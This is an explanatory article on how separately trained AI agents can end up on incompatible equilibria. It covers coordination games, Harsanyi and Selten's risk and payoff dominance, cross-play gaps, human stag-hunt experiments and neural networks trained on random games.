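# How independently trained AI agents choose among several possible equilibria

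## Why good agents can fail together

In game theory, equilibrium selection is the question of how players settle on one of several stable outcomes in a game. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies train AI agents separately and then release them into the same streets and markets. Each agent may have learned a good way of acting with others, but those ways may still be incompatible.

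Suppose two driverless cars meet head-on in a lane wide enough for one. Cars made by Alder let the car that entered the lane first drive through, while the other backs out. Cars made by Birch give priority to the car going uphill. Each rule works when both cars have the same maker. But when an Alder car that entered first meets a Birch car going uphill, both drive forward and block each other. When the Alder car entered second and the Birch car is going downhill, both back out and neither gets through. Neither maker could have found this problem by testing its cars only with other cars it made.

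Something like this may have happened in Austin, Texas, in October 2026. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of a three-way stand-off between robotaxis from Zoox, Waymo and Tesla. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *无人驾驶名场面* (2026) that the street was narrow, with cars parked on both sides. The Waymo kept inching forward while the Tesla reversed more than once to make room, without success. The outlet blamed separate algorithms that could not negotiate who goes first. That is plausible, but a video cannot establish it, and a lack of room would look much the same.

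### The basic terms

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' actions as well as their own. It has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of strategies is for each player. An AI agent usually plays on behalf of a person, group or other entity, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the principal. For example, the passengers in self-driving cars are the principals, and they arrive late if the cars jam.

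A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Many everyday equilibria are conventions, which are arbitrary shared rules, such as driving on the left, that work only if others follow them. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) traces the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who described a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) compares conventions to languages, because two agents can work together if they both speak English or both speak French. It adds that some conventions produce far better results than others, so agents can share a convention and still do poorly.

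Miscoordination happens when each player follows a strategy from a different equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues use the word only for agents with the same objectives, and classify failures between agents with different objectives as conflict. The broader definition is more useful for studying equilibrium selection, because players whose objectives partly differ can also fail to coordinate by following incompatible rules.

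### Three small games

Two cars approach each other on an unmarked road, and each must keep to its own left or right. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game. Both cars keeping left is an equilibrium, both keeping right is another, and the two are symmetric. An agent that reasons only from the payoffs, however well, has no reason to prefer either. In a third equilibrium, each car picks a side by tossing a fair coin, but each car's expected payoff is only 0.5 because they pick the same side half the time.

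This game is easy if the agents can talk to each other. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents want the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none of them has a reason to lie. They expect better communication to remove many such failures as AI systems improve, and see the remaining danger mainly where decisions take a split second or messages use too many resources.

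The stag hunt, a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, poses a different problem. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the other, meaning it gives every player more. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average, which is better than hunting hare only when p is above three quarters. Two hunters who agree about which outcome is better can therefore still settle for the worse one, because each needs to be fairly sure that the other will hunt stag, and the other has the same doubt. Risk dominance, the game theorists John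 Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion that favours the safer equilibrium, selects hare at these payoffs.

In the concert game, usually called Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to spend the evening together, but the row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers Stravinsky. Each has to choose a hall without speaking to the other.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
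| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both friends going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. They prefer either outcome to an evening apart, but each has a different favourite. They miss each other if both insist on their own favourite or if both give way. There is also an equilibrium in which they randomise, each going to their own favourite with probability two thirds. They then meet only four times in nine and average 2/3 each, which is less than the 1 a friend gets from meeting at the other's favourite.

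An announcement doesn't settle the choice as easily here, because each friend wants to be the one who makes it. The choice of equilibrium also determines how the gains are split. An agent that always gave way would always coordinate with a stubborn partner, but its principal would get the smaller payoff every time. The cars in the narrow lane are in a situation more like this one than like the one on the open road, because one of them has to reverse.

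### Why "play a Nash strategy" is not enough

In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, a Nash strategy, meaning an agent's part of some Nash equilibrium, is a sound choice. Suppose that in chess, White plays a strategy from one equilibrium and Black plays a strategy from another. White's strategy guarantees White at least a certain amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent. Black's strategy holds White to at most that amount, so White gets exactly the value, just as in either original equilibrium. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes optimal strategies in such games as interchangeable for this reason. A developer can therefore make a strong chess program without knowing whom it will face.

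The guarantee does not hold in the three games above. Each action in each table belongs to some equilibrium, so the advice does not rule out either one. On the open road, "keep left" and "keep right" are both Nash strategies, and a car that follows one will crash into a car that follows the other. The definition of equilibrium takes the other player's strategy as given, but an agent that meets a stranger does not know that strategy.

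Zero-shot coordination is the task of coordinating with a separately trained agent at the first meeting, without exchanging strategies beforehand. Treutlein and colleagues treat it as equilibrium selection among optimal policies in games where all players receive the same payoff. They note that equilibrium selection is harder in general because players can prefer different equilibria.

### Self-play and cross-play

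Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. As Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, one agent controls both players and repeatedly improves both strategies. If the process converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium. Self-play has produced superhuman play in chess, Go and poker.

At the start of training on the open road, both copies choose left or right more or less at random. If chance tips them slightly towards left, so that each chooses it with probability 0.52, then left scores 0.52 on average and right scores 0.48. Training therefore makes both copies choose left more often, which raises left's average score further. Eventually both always keep left and get a perfect score of 1. If chance had favoured right, they would have ended up always keeping right, with the same score.

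Further practice doesn't expose the agents to other equilibria. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) explains that once they have found one equilibrium, neither has a reason to explore another alone. The same paper attributes the success of self-play in zero-sum games to their having a single equilibrium. The interchangeability of equilibria in these games is a better explanation, since some zero-sum games have several equilibria and self-play still works in them.

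Now suppose two teams train their agents separately. Each agent scores 1 in self-play and is equally likely to have learned left or right. When paired, the two agents have a one-half chance of matching and scoring 1. Otherwise they clash and score 0, so the average across possible pairs is 0.5. Treutlein and colleagues give the same example with robots that learn to swerve left or right and crash half the time when they meet robots from another training run. But if neither agent adapts, any particular pair either always succeeds or always fails.

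With k equally good and equally likely conventions, the average falls to 1/k, so agents trained separately can do worse in a game with more conventions. A common influence on training raises the average. If each team has probability q of learning left, the average is q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.82 when q is 0.9. Two teams that have never communicated can therefore coordinate quite well if something in their tools or data pushes both toward the same convention.

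A team cannot learn from self-play testing which case it is in, because its own agent scores 1 either way. It can find out through cross-play, which tests separately trained agents together. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train several agents and enter the score of every pairing in a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells. The gap is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. A large gap means that the agents rely heavily on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

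In most studies, the "separate" agents come from one program run with different random seeds, so they are less separate than agents trained by two companies. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this makes the results look better than they should. They built 22 variants of one training method for the cooperative card game Yokai, discarded eleven whose agents scored too low in self-play, and compared the rest. Agents from different variants averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same variant. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one game and one method, which its inventors had designed for playing with unfamiliar partners. Two companies may use different methods.

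In more complex games, the gap can be very large. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. On one kitchen layout, agents trained by self-play averaged 172 with partners from the same training run and 36 with partners from other runs. On another layout, the averages were 145 and −81.

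The same paper contains the best evidence that the gap can close. Chirra and colleagues asked language models to write the cooks' strategies as computer code, with the stated aim of working well with unknown partners. The models could test their drafts only in self-play. On the first of those layouts, strategies by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 when paired with themselves and 196 when paired with strategies from separate runs. On the second, they scored 174 and 172. Runs of one model share everything the model learned beforehand, which may explain part of this compatibility, but the researchers found that strategies by different companies' models were compatible too.

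Ordinary training does not always produce agents that coordinate poorly with agents from other runs. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested driving agents from five separate training runs, transferred between cities (for example, from Boston to Singapore), and found that they did about as well with one another as with their own copies. Having several equilibria makes miscoordination possible, but whether it happens depends on which equilibrium each agent learns.

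Agents trained on different data can fail to coordinate more often than agents that choose at random. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while base models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment lacks a comparison pair trained on the same country's rules, and the extra training itself could have caused some of the failures. Still, a failure rate of 77.5% is what one would expect from two drivers who each obey a different country's law. Both models would have passed a test in isolation, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025), which announced this work, criticizes developers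 for building and testing AI systems that way even though the systems will soon interact.

Several things can decide which equilibrium a pair of agents reaches, or whether they reach one at all. Agents may favor an equilibrium that gives everyone a higher payoff or exposes them to less risk. If payoffs are equal, they may settle on a focal point, an option that stands out to both. Habits that each agent acquired in training, through data or luck, also matter. Agents that can talk may bargain over the equilibrium. Before that, their principals choose which agents to send, and the researcher Jesse Clifton has modelled this choice as a separate game. The principals or their developers can also agree on a rule before the agents meet, much as a country picks one side of the road to drive on.

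## The stag hunt and Harsanyi and Selten's theory

Separately trained agents would always choose the same equilibrium if they all followed one theory that selected a single equilibrium in every game. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed such a theory in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. According to van Damme's *Strategic equilibrium* (2002), they wanted the solution to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, regardless of the setting in which people play it. In their theory, what the players have done or learned before doesn't affect the solution.

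### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In the stag hunt, payoff dominance favours the equilibrium in which both hunt stag, because each hunter gets 4 instead of the 3 from hunting hare. Risk dominance depends on how confident a player must be about the partner's choice for each action to be the better one. Stag is better only if the partner will hunt stag with probability above 3/4. Economists call the share of beliefs that favour an action the size of its basin of attraction, which here is 1/4 for Stag and 3/4 for Hare.

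For games with two players and two actions each, Harsanyi and Selten's test compares equilibria by how much each player would lose by being the only one to switch. When both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to Hare gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. When both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to Stag gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses risk-dominates the other. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for Stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for Hare, so Hare risk-dominates Stag.

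The multiplication looks arbitrary, but it is equivalent to adding up the confidence that an equilibrium demands. Suppose player i loses aᵢ by leaving equilibrium A alone and bᵢ by leaving equilibrium B alone. That player prefers A's action when the partner plays A with probability above bᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ). A demands less confidence in total than B when the two thresholds sum to less than 1:

b₁/(a₁ + b₁) + b₂/(a₂ + b₂) < 1

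Clearing the fractions gives a₁a₂ > b₁b₂, the product test. In the stag hunt, the thresholds sum to 1.5 for Stag and 0.5 for Hare.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the test from axioms. The test must always give a result, which can be a tie, and it must give a tie when the game is symmetric and the players prefer opposite equilibria. Two games with the same best replies must get the same result. Raising one player's payoff at an equilibrium must never make the test less favorable to that equilibrium. In two-by-two games, only the product test meets all these conditions.

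### The tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance for larger games using the tracing procedure, which models how players reason when they know that one of two equilibria is the solution but do not yet know which.

The players start by forming a prior, a provisional guess about what the other will do. In the stag hunt, a hunter supposes that the partner already knows the solution, and assigns probability z to that solution being Stag. The hunter will hunt stag if z is above 3/4. The partner cannot observe z and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and so expects this hunter to choose Stag with probability 1/4. Both hunters reason this way, so each has a prior of 1/4 that the other will hunt stag.

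Each hunter then chooses the best plan against the prior. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4 × 1/4 = 1 and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so both plan to hunt hare.

From there the hunters gradually replace the prior with each other's actual plans. At each point in the linear version of the procedure, a hunter evaluates an action by the formula

(1 − t) × (payoff against the prior) + t × (payoff against the partner's current plan)

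while t rises from 0 to 1. At t = 0 only the prior counts, and at t = 1 the hunters are playing the original game. Since the partner plans Hare, Stag is worth (1 − t) × 1 + t × 0 = 1 − t, which is below 3 throughout. Neither hunter ever changes plan, and the procedure ends with both hunting hare, in agreement with the product test.

The adjustment matters more when the initial plans differ. Suppose that, for some outside reason, the prior gives Ann a probability of 0.5 of hunting stag and Ben a probability of 0.9. Ann expects 3.6 from Stag and plans to hunt it, while Ben expects only 2 and plans Hare. As t rises, each puts more weight on the other's plan. Stag is then worth 3.6(1 − t) to Ann, which falls to 3 at t = 1/6, and 2(1 − t) + 4t to Ben, which reaches 3 only at t = 1/2. Ann therefore switches first, and they finish at Hare. With priors of 0.7 for Ann and 1 for Ben, Ben would switch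 first and they would finish at Stag.

With priors of 2/3 and 1, both players would want to switch at t = 1/4, so the linear procedure has no unique answer. Harsanyi and Selten's logarithmic version resolves such ties by adding a small penalty for giving any action a probability close to zero, which leaves a single path.

The procedure's result thus depends heavily on its starting point. Liu (2011) showed in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure* that for any Nash equilibrium there is some prior from which linear tracing leads to it. Much therefore depends on the assumption that all values of z are equally likely, which van Damme and Carlsson (1993) consider somewhat ad hoc in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. Cao and Dang (2022) also point out in *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium* that with more than two players, linear tracing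 can end at an equilibrium that is not "perfect", meaning that it does not survive a small chance of mistakes.

### Which criterion comes first

Harsanyi and Selten's theory chooses Stag, even though risk dominance, the best-known idea in their 1988 book, favors Hare. Their procedure lists the candidate equilibria, which in this game are both players hunting stag and both hunting hare, and then compares them. Payoff dominance has priority, so a candidate that gives every player a higher payoff than another beats it, however risky it is. Risk dominance decides only where payoff dominance gives no ranking. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, adds the qualification that where perfect symmetry prevents players from singling out an equilibrium, Harsanyi and Selten take that uncertainty into account before they compare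 payoffs.

Harsanyi and Selten chose this order because they thought rational players should be able to rely on one another to pursue a common interest. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming collective rationality, when the theory was supposed to explain how individuals reach it.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking beforehand may not help the hunters trust each other. Suppose that two hare hunters get in each other's way and earn 2 each, while a lone hare hunter still earns 3. A hunter who intends to hunt hare then earns more if the partner goes after the stag. Such a hunter would therefore also promise to hunt stag, so the partner learns nothing from the promise. If a hare is always worth 3, a hare hunter has no such reason to lie, and the argument is weaker. Van Damme reports that Harsanyi and Selten discussed this argument in their postscript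 and conceded that players cannot be expected to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless payoff dominance is part of their idea of rationality from the start.

Harsanyi later abandoned payoff dominance. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from this a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one. This theory compares all the equilibria at once instead of in pairs. In the stag hunt, it selects Hare, whereas the earlier theory selected Stag.

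Because of this reversal, agents that follow different theories can fail to coordinate, even when each theory is a careful account of rational play by a Nobel laureate in economics. If one developer built an agent on the 1988 book and another built one on the 1995 article, the first agent would hunt stag alone and get 0, while the second would hunt hare and get 3.

### The concert game and Nash's product

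Payoff dominance cannot select an equilibrium when the players prefer different ones. In the version of the concert game below, the row player cares more about Bach than before.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If one friend deviates from either equilibrium while the other doesn't, the one who deviates gets nothing and so loses their whole payoff. The product of the two friends' losses is 3 × 1 = 3 for Bach and 1 × 2 = 2 for Stravinsky, so Bach risk-dominates. The row player will choose Bach if the column player does so with probability above 1/4, and the column player will choose Bach if the row player does so with probability above 2/3. These thresholds sum to 11/12, just under 1, which also favors Bach.

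Rescaling one player's payoffs does not affect the result. If the column player's payoffs were ten times as large, the products would be 30 and 20, and the rule would still select Bach. A rule that chose the equilibrium with the larger total payoff would switch to Stravinsky, because the totals would go from 4 against 3 to 13 against 21. A rule that doesn't depend on scale is useful when two agents act for different principals, since there may be no common unit for comparing what an outcome is worth to each principal.

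In the earlier version, where each friend's favourite concert was worth 2 to them and the other was worth 1, the products tie at 2. Harsanyi and Selten's theory uses only the payoffs and must treat symmetric players alike, so it cannot pick one concert over the other. It prescribes the equilibrium in which both friends randomise, although both would do better by going to either concert together.

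The product rule comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. Nash studied two people who each demand a payoff and receive it only if the demands are compatible. Many pairs of demands are equilibria, and he proposed the pair with the largest product of the two people's gains over having no agreement. When failing to match gives both players zero, as in the concert game, Harsanyi and Selten's product of losses equals Nash's product of gains. They intended this, writing that the "Nash property is not an unintended by-product of our theory". In the stag hunt, the two products are largest at different equilibria, because a hunter who abandons the stag still catches a hare. The product of the payoffs is 16 for Stag and 9 for Hare, but the product of the losses is 1 for Stag and 9 for Hare.

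The test selects Bach, which gives the column player a payoff of 1, although Stravinsky is also stable and would have given them 2. Moving from Stravinsky to Bach triples the row player's payoff and halves the column player's, and the product rises whenever one player's payoff rises by a larger factor than the other's falls. The row player does not have to compensate the column player. The column player also doesn't get a turn at their preferred outcome if they play again, because the theory gives the same answer every time.

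Nash's own rule would give the worse-off friend slightly more if the friends could follow a shared random draw. They would go to Bach three times in four, for average payoffs of 2.5 and 1.25. Either way, the product is only one standard of fairness, and an agent trained to another standard may not accept it.

### Rare mistakes and noisy payoffs

Two later arguments support risk dominance without assuming that the players have studied Harsanyi and Selten. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published one of them in 1993, and Peyton Young independently published a similar one that year. In a simple version, a large population plays the stag hunt repeatedly with changing partners. Each hunter chooses whatever would have been best against the population's previous round of play, but occasionally makes a mistake.

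If everyone hunts stag, about a quarter of the population must switch to hare by mistake in the same round before hare becomes the best reply for the rest. If everyone hunts hare, about three quarters must switch by mistake before stag becomes the best reply. Both events are rare, and as mistakes become less frequent, the switch from hare to stag becomes even less likely relative to the switch from stag to hare. In the long run, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium. Neural networks that learn from each other's play on random games also tend to pick risk-dominant equilibria.

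Reaching the long-run outcome can take a very long time, though. With 100 hunters who each make a mistake 1% of the time, the chance that at least 25 do so in the same round is about 1 in 10²⁷, so a population that starts out hunting stag would in practice keep doing so. Selection is much faster if hunters interact only with their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed, also in 1993. Suppose the hunters stand in a circle and each plays with the person on either side. Two adjacent hare hunters are then enough to make Hare spread round the circle. The next hunter along has one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare, so the probability of facing a stag hunter is 1/2. This is below the required 3/4, so this hunter switches to Hare, and the hunter after that then does the same.

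The outcome also depends on how players learn. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that players can settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium if they imitate successful players instead of calculating a best reply. When nearly everyone hunts hare and the only two stag hunters happen to meet, they earn 4 while everyone else earns 3, and the others copy them.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme based the other argument on slightly noisy information. Suppose a hare is worth x, which could be anything from below 0 to above 4, and each hunter sees x with a small error. A hunter who is sure that x is above 4 will choose Hare whatever the partner does. If a hunter's estimate is just under 4, the partner's estimate has about an even chance of being higher, and the partner may well then be in the range where Hare is the only sensible choice. For the first hunter, Stag is therefore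 worth at most about half of 4, or 2, much less than a hare.

So this hunter chooses Hare too, and the range in which both hunters must do so extends further down. The same reasoning applies at each lower estimate until it stops at x = 2, where an even chance of 4 is worth as much as the hare. The same argument also works upwards from values of x below 0, where Stag is the only sensible choice, and it too stops at 2. Each hunter therefore hunts stag when the hare seems worth less than 2 and hunts hare when it seems worth more, so at x = 3 they hunt hare. The product test gives the same dividing line, since (4 − x)² is greater than x² only when x is below 2. The result holds however small the errors are, provided that the hunters started out thinking that a wide range of values was possible.

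The result does not hold under a different kind of noise. Van Damme and Carlsson consider hunters who each have an independent chance ε of coming across an irresistible hare. If the partner hunts stag unless tempted away, a hunter who has not met such a hare expects 4(1 − ε) from Stag. This is at least as much as the 3 from Hare when ε is no more than 1/4, so hunting stag together remains an equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right model depends on the situation.

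The arguments also give different results in larger groups. Suppose ten hunters catch the stag only if all ten take part. The argument from noisy payoffs selects Stag only if a hare is worth less than 10% of a share of the stag. The limit is about 18% under Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance and 50% under a simple product of losses. In games with more than two equilibria, risk dominance can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

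### What people do

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pools data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 human participants, who could not talk and did not keep the same partner throughout. Some of these games differed from the one above only in the value of the hare. The table below converts their payoffs to the scale used here, on which a share of the stag is worth 4.

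| Value of a hare | Confidence needed for Stag | Participants | Chose Stag in round 1 | Chose Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 33% | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 90 | 69% | 90% |
| 2.75 | 69% | 90 | 73% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 110 | 60% | 56% |
| 3.2 | 80% | 80 | 41% | 13% |

Neither criterion predicts these results. If people followed payoff dominance, every figure would be close to 100%, and if they followed risk dominance, the last three rows would be close to 0% by round 8. The size of the basin of attraction does help predict them. Fewer people choose Stag when it requires more confidence that others will choose it too, and this relationship gets stronger with experience. The rows come from experiments with different procedures, so the sharp drop between the last two may not be due to the payoffs alone.

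In the game with a hare worth 3, the 56% average combines groups that behaved very differently. By round 8, everybody was hunting stag in at least one session and nobody was in at least one other. The payoffs were equivalent, so they can't explain the split, which most likely came from differences in procedure or from what the participants happened to see in the first few rounds.

Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which participants played 16 different stag hunts on one screen for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In the final round, the share choosing Stag ranged from 9% in the game where it was riskiest to 97% in the game where it was safest. Only 40% chose Stag in one game where it was risk-dominant, while 50% chose it in another where Hare was strongly risk-dominant. When the researchers presented two of the games in isolation to other participants, considerably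 more of them chose Stag. This is hard to reconcile with Harsanyi and Selten's requirement that only the structure of the game should matter.

People do not reliably coordinate even when payoff dominance and risk dominance favor the same equilibrium. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes a two-by-two game of this kind in which only half the participants chose that equilibrium's strategy.

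People in larger groups find it harder to trust one another. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students play a stag hunt with seven levels of effort. Each student chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number in the group, minus $0.10 times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the students learned the lowest number and usually nothing else.

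Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium for any number, and everyone choosing 7 payoff-dominates the rest. But Crawford reports that the students' first choices were widely spread, and that within ten rounds 72% of them had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so choosing 7 carried no risk. Immediately 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% of the students reached the lowest effort within five rounds.

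The size of the group explains much of this. For a student who thinks the others will each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the student needs to be more than 50% sure that the partner will choose 7. With 15 others who choose independently, the student needs to be more than 95% sure of each of them, because 0.95 to the 15th power is only 0.46. Payoff dominance selects the highest effort in groups of any size, but Crawford notes that most people seem to regard it as a good bet only in a small group.

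Experience with other games can lead people to the better equilibrium. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) gave participants a series of similar but not identical stag hunts, repeating an experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000). When a convention emerged, play converged on the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Because the games kept changing, participants could not just repeat an action that had worked before, so they seem to have learned a principle for choosing between equilibria and applied it to new games.

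## Neural networks trained on a billion random games

A learning agent can come to follow risk dominance without being programmed to. In *Deep Learning to Play Games* (2024), the economists Condorelli and Furlan trained two neural networks against each other on random payoff tables. In nearly all two-by-two games with several equilibria, the networks settled on the risk-dominant one. The figures below come from the expanded version of the study, *Deep Learning Across Games* (May 2025). A companion website lets anyone enter a payoff table and see what the trained networks play.

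### One step of training

Each network receives the whole payoff table, which is eight numbers for a two-by-two game, and outputs a probability for each of its actions. One network always plays the rows and the other always plays the columns. A network's response depends on its weights, several hundred thousand adjustable values that start random. A program generates new payoffs for every training game, so practically none of the roughly 1.07 billion games repeat.

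After each game, each network changes its weights to reduce its own regret. A player's regret is the payoff of its best action against the other's strategy, minus the payoff of the strategy it used. Both players have zero regret exactly when they play a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the game is the stag hunt, with payoffs of 4 each for a shared stag, 0 for hunting it alone and 3 for a hare, and both networks choose Stag with probability 0.5. Stag is then worth 2 on average and Hare is worth 3. The even mixture earns 2.5, so each network has a regret of 0.5. The training program calculates how each weight affects the square of this regret and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. Both networks become a little more likely to choose Hare. If both now choose Stag with probability 0.4, Stag is worth only 1.6, and training on the next game of this kind moves them further toward Hare. The shift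 stops when both always choose Hare and have no regret. If they had started with a probability of Stag above 3/4, they would have ended up always choosing Stag, also with no regret.

The networks play 128 games at a time, and each update uses the average of the adjustments from those games. Condorelli and Furlan squared the regret because training directly on payoffs did not stabilize. Squaring makes the adjustments shrink as the regret shrinks.

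An untrained network favors no action, so its initial play is roughly a coin toss. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a coin toss, which explains why the networks move toward it. When the players prefer different equilibria, the outcome also depends on how fast each player's strategy changes. Consider the concert game where Bach gives the row player 3 and the column player 1, and Stravinsky gives them 1 and 2. At the start, the row player would gain 0.5 by switching fully to Bach, while the column player would gain only 0.25 by switching fully to Stravinsky, so the row player moves faster. It also needs a smaller shift to change the other player's best choice. Bach becomes better for the column player once the row player's probability of choosing Bach passes 2/3, whereas Stravinsky becomes better for the row player only if the column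 player's probability of choosing Bach falls below 1/4. Both players therefore end up at Bach, the risk-dominant equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium the networks reach

After training, the networks played 131,072 new games of each size. In two-by-two games, the larger of the two players' regrets averaged 0.001, on a scale adjusted for the spread of payoffs, compared with 0.259 for random play. In three-by-three games, it averaged 0.012, compared with 0.213. So the networks played close to an equilibrium nearly all the time.

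About one in eight of the two-by-two games had several equilibria, and in 99% of those games the networks chose the risk-dominant one. The risk-dominant equilibrium often also pays both players more, so games like the stag hunt, where the two criteria conflict, are a better test of which criterion the networks follow. In these games, the networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium 97.6% of the time and the payoff-dominant one 1.5% of the time, so both players almost always earned less than they could have.

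In three-by-three games, Condorelli and Furlan used the tracing procedure to find the risk-dominant equilibrium. The networks chose this equilibrium 76% of the time overall. When it differed from the payoff-dominant equilibrium, they chose the risk-dominant one 65% of the time and the payoff-dominant one 29% of the time. Risk dominance therefore only partly describes how the networks learned to play these larger games.

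Other ways of producing game-playing programs have not all led to the same kind of equilibrium. In a 2021 study by Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé, which Condorelli and Furlan cite, rules of play mutated and competed, and they too arrived at risk dominance in two-by-two games. But in an experiment that Selten and three colleagues published in 2003, students wrote programs for three-by-three games and revised them after seeing how the programs did against one another. When a game had several equilibria in which neither player randomised, the programs favoured the one with the largest total payoff.

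### Swapped roles, reordered actions and hidden payoffs

Condorelli and Furlan checked whether the networks' choices depended on details that should not matter. They measured changes on a scale from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1, for no overlap. In two-by-two games with several equilibria, swapping the players' roles or reordering the actions changed the strategies by less than 0.01 on average. In three-by-three games, the average changes were between about 0.04 and 0.07. Adding an action that was always worse than another usually made little difference, but in about one game in a hundred it reversed the choice almost completely.

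The reordering test matters most for agents that have not trained together. Two networks with shared training could have learned to choose whichever equilibrium came first in the table, but that convention would fail with a partner that listed the actions differently. These networks did not rely on such a convention. This is a drawback on the unmarked road, where left and right differ only in name, so a network that ignores names and order can do no better than choose at random.

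Each network could also see the other's payoffs, which agents working for different principals often cannot do. If each saw only its own, the partner's two actions would seem equally likely, because one player's payoffs in these random tables carry no information about the other's. Both networks would still lean towards Hare in the stag hunt. In the concert game, each would lean towards its own favourite, so they would usually fail to coordinate. Players with opposed preferences can coordinate by risk dominance only if each knows roughly what the other stands to lose.

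### Would networks from different runs coordinate?

The detailed results come from one pair of networks that trained together. Condorelli and Furlan repeated the training with other random seeds and found little or no difference in behaviour. They also trained pairs with half as many neurons, twice as many, or a different design for each player. Across all two-by-two games, these pairs' strategies differed from the original pair's by about 0.01 on average.

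The experiment did not pair networks from different runs, so it shows a common tendency but does not test cross-play. Cross-play would probably go well in two-by-two games. Even if the whole difference of 0.01 came from games with several equilibria, the networks would choose differently in only about one such game in ten. But these runs used the same training method and the same random mix of games, and agents from two companies may share neither.

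Training on a different mix of games can change which equilibrium the networks choose. Condorelli and Furlan trained new pairs of networks on a quarter of the possible two-by-two games and tested them on the rest. When that quarter contained every kind of strategic situation, the new networks played the test games well, with an average regret of 0.007, and mostly made the same choices as the original pair. Another quarter left out some kinds of situation entirely, including most games whose only equilibrium involves randomising. Networks trained on it had an average regret of 0.206 on the remaining games, close to the regret from random play.

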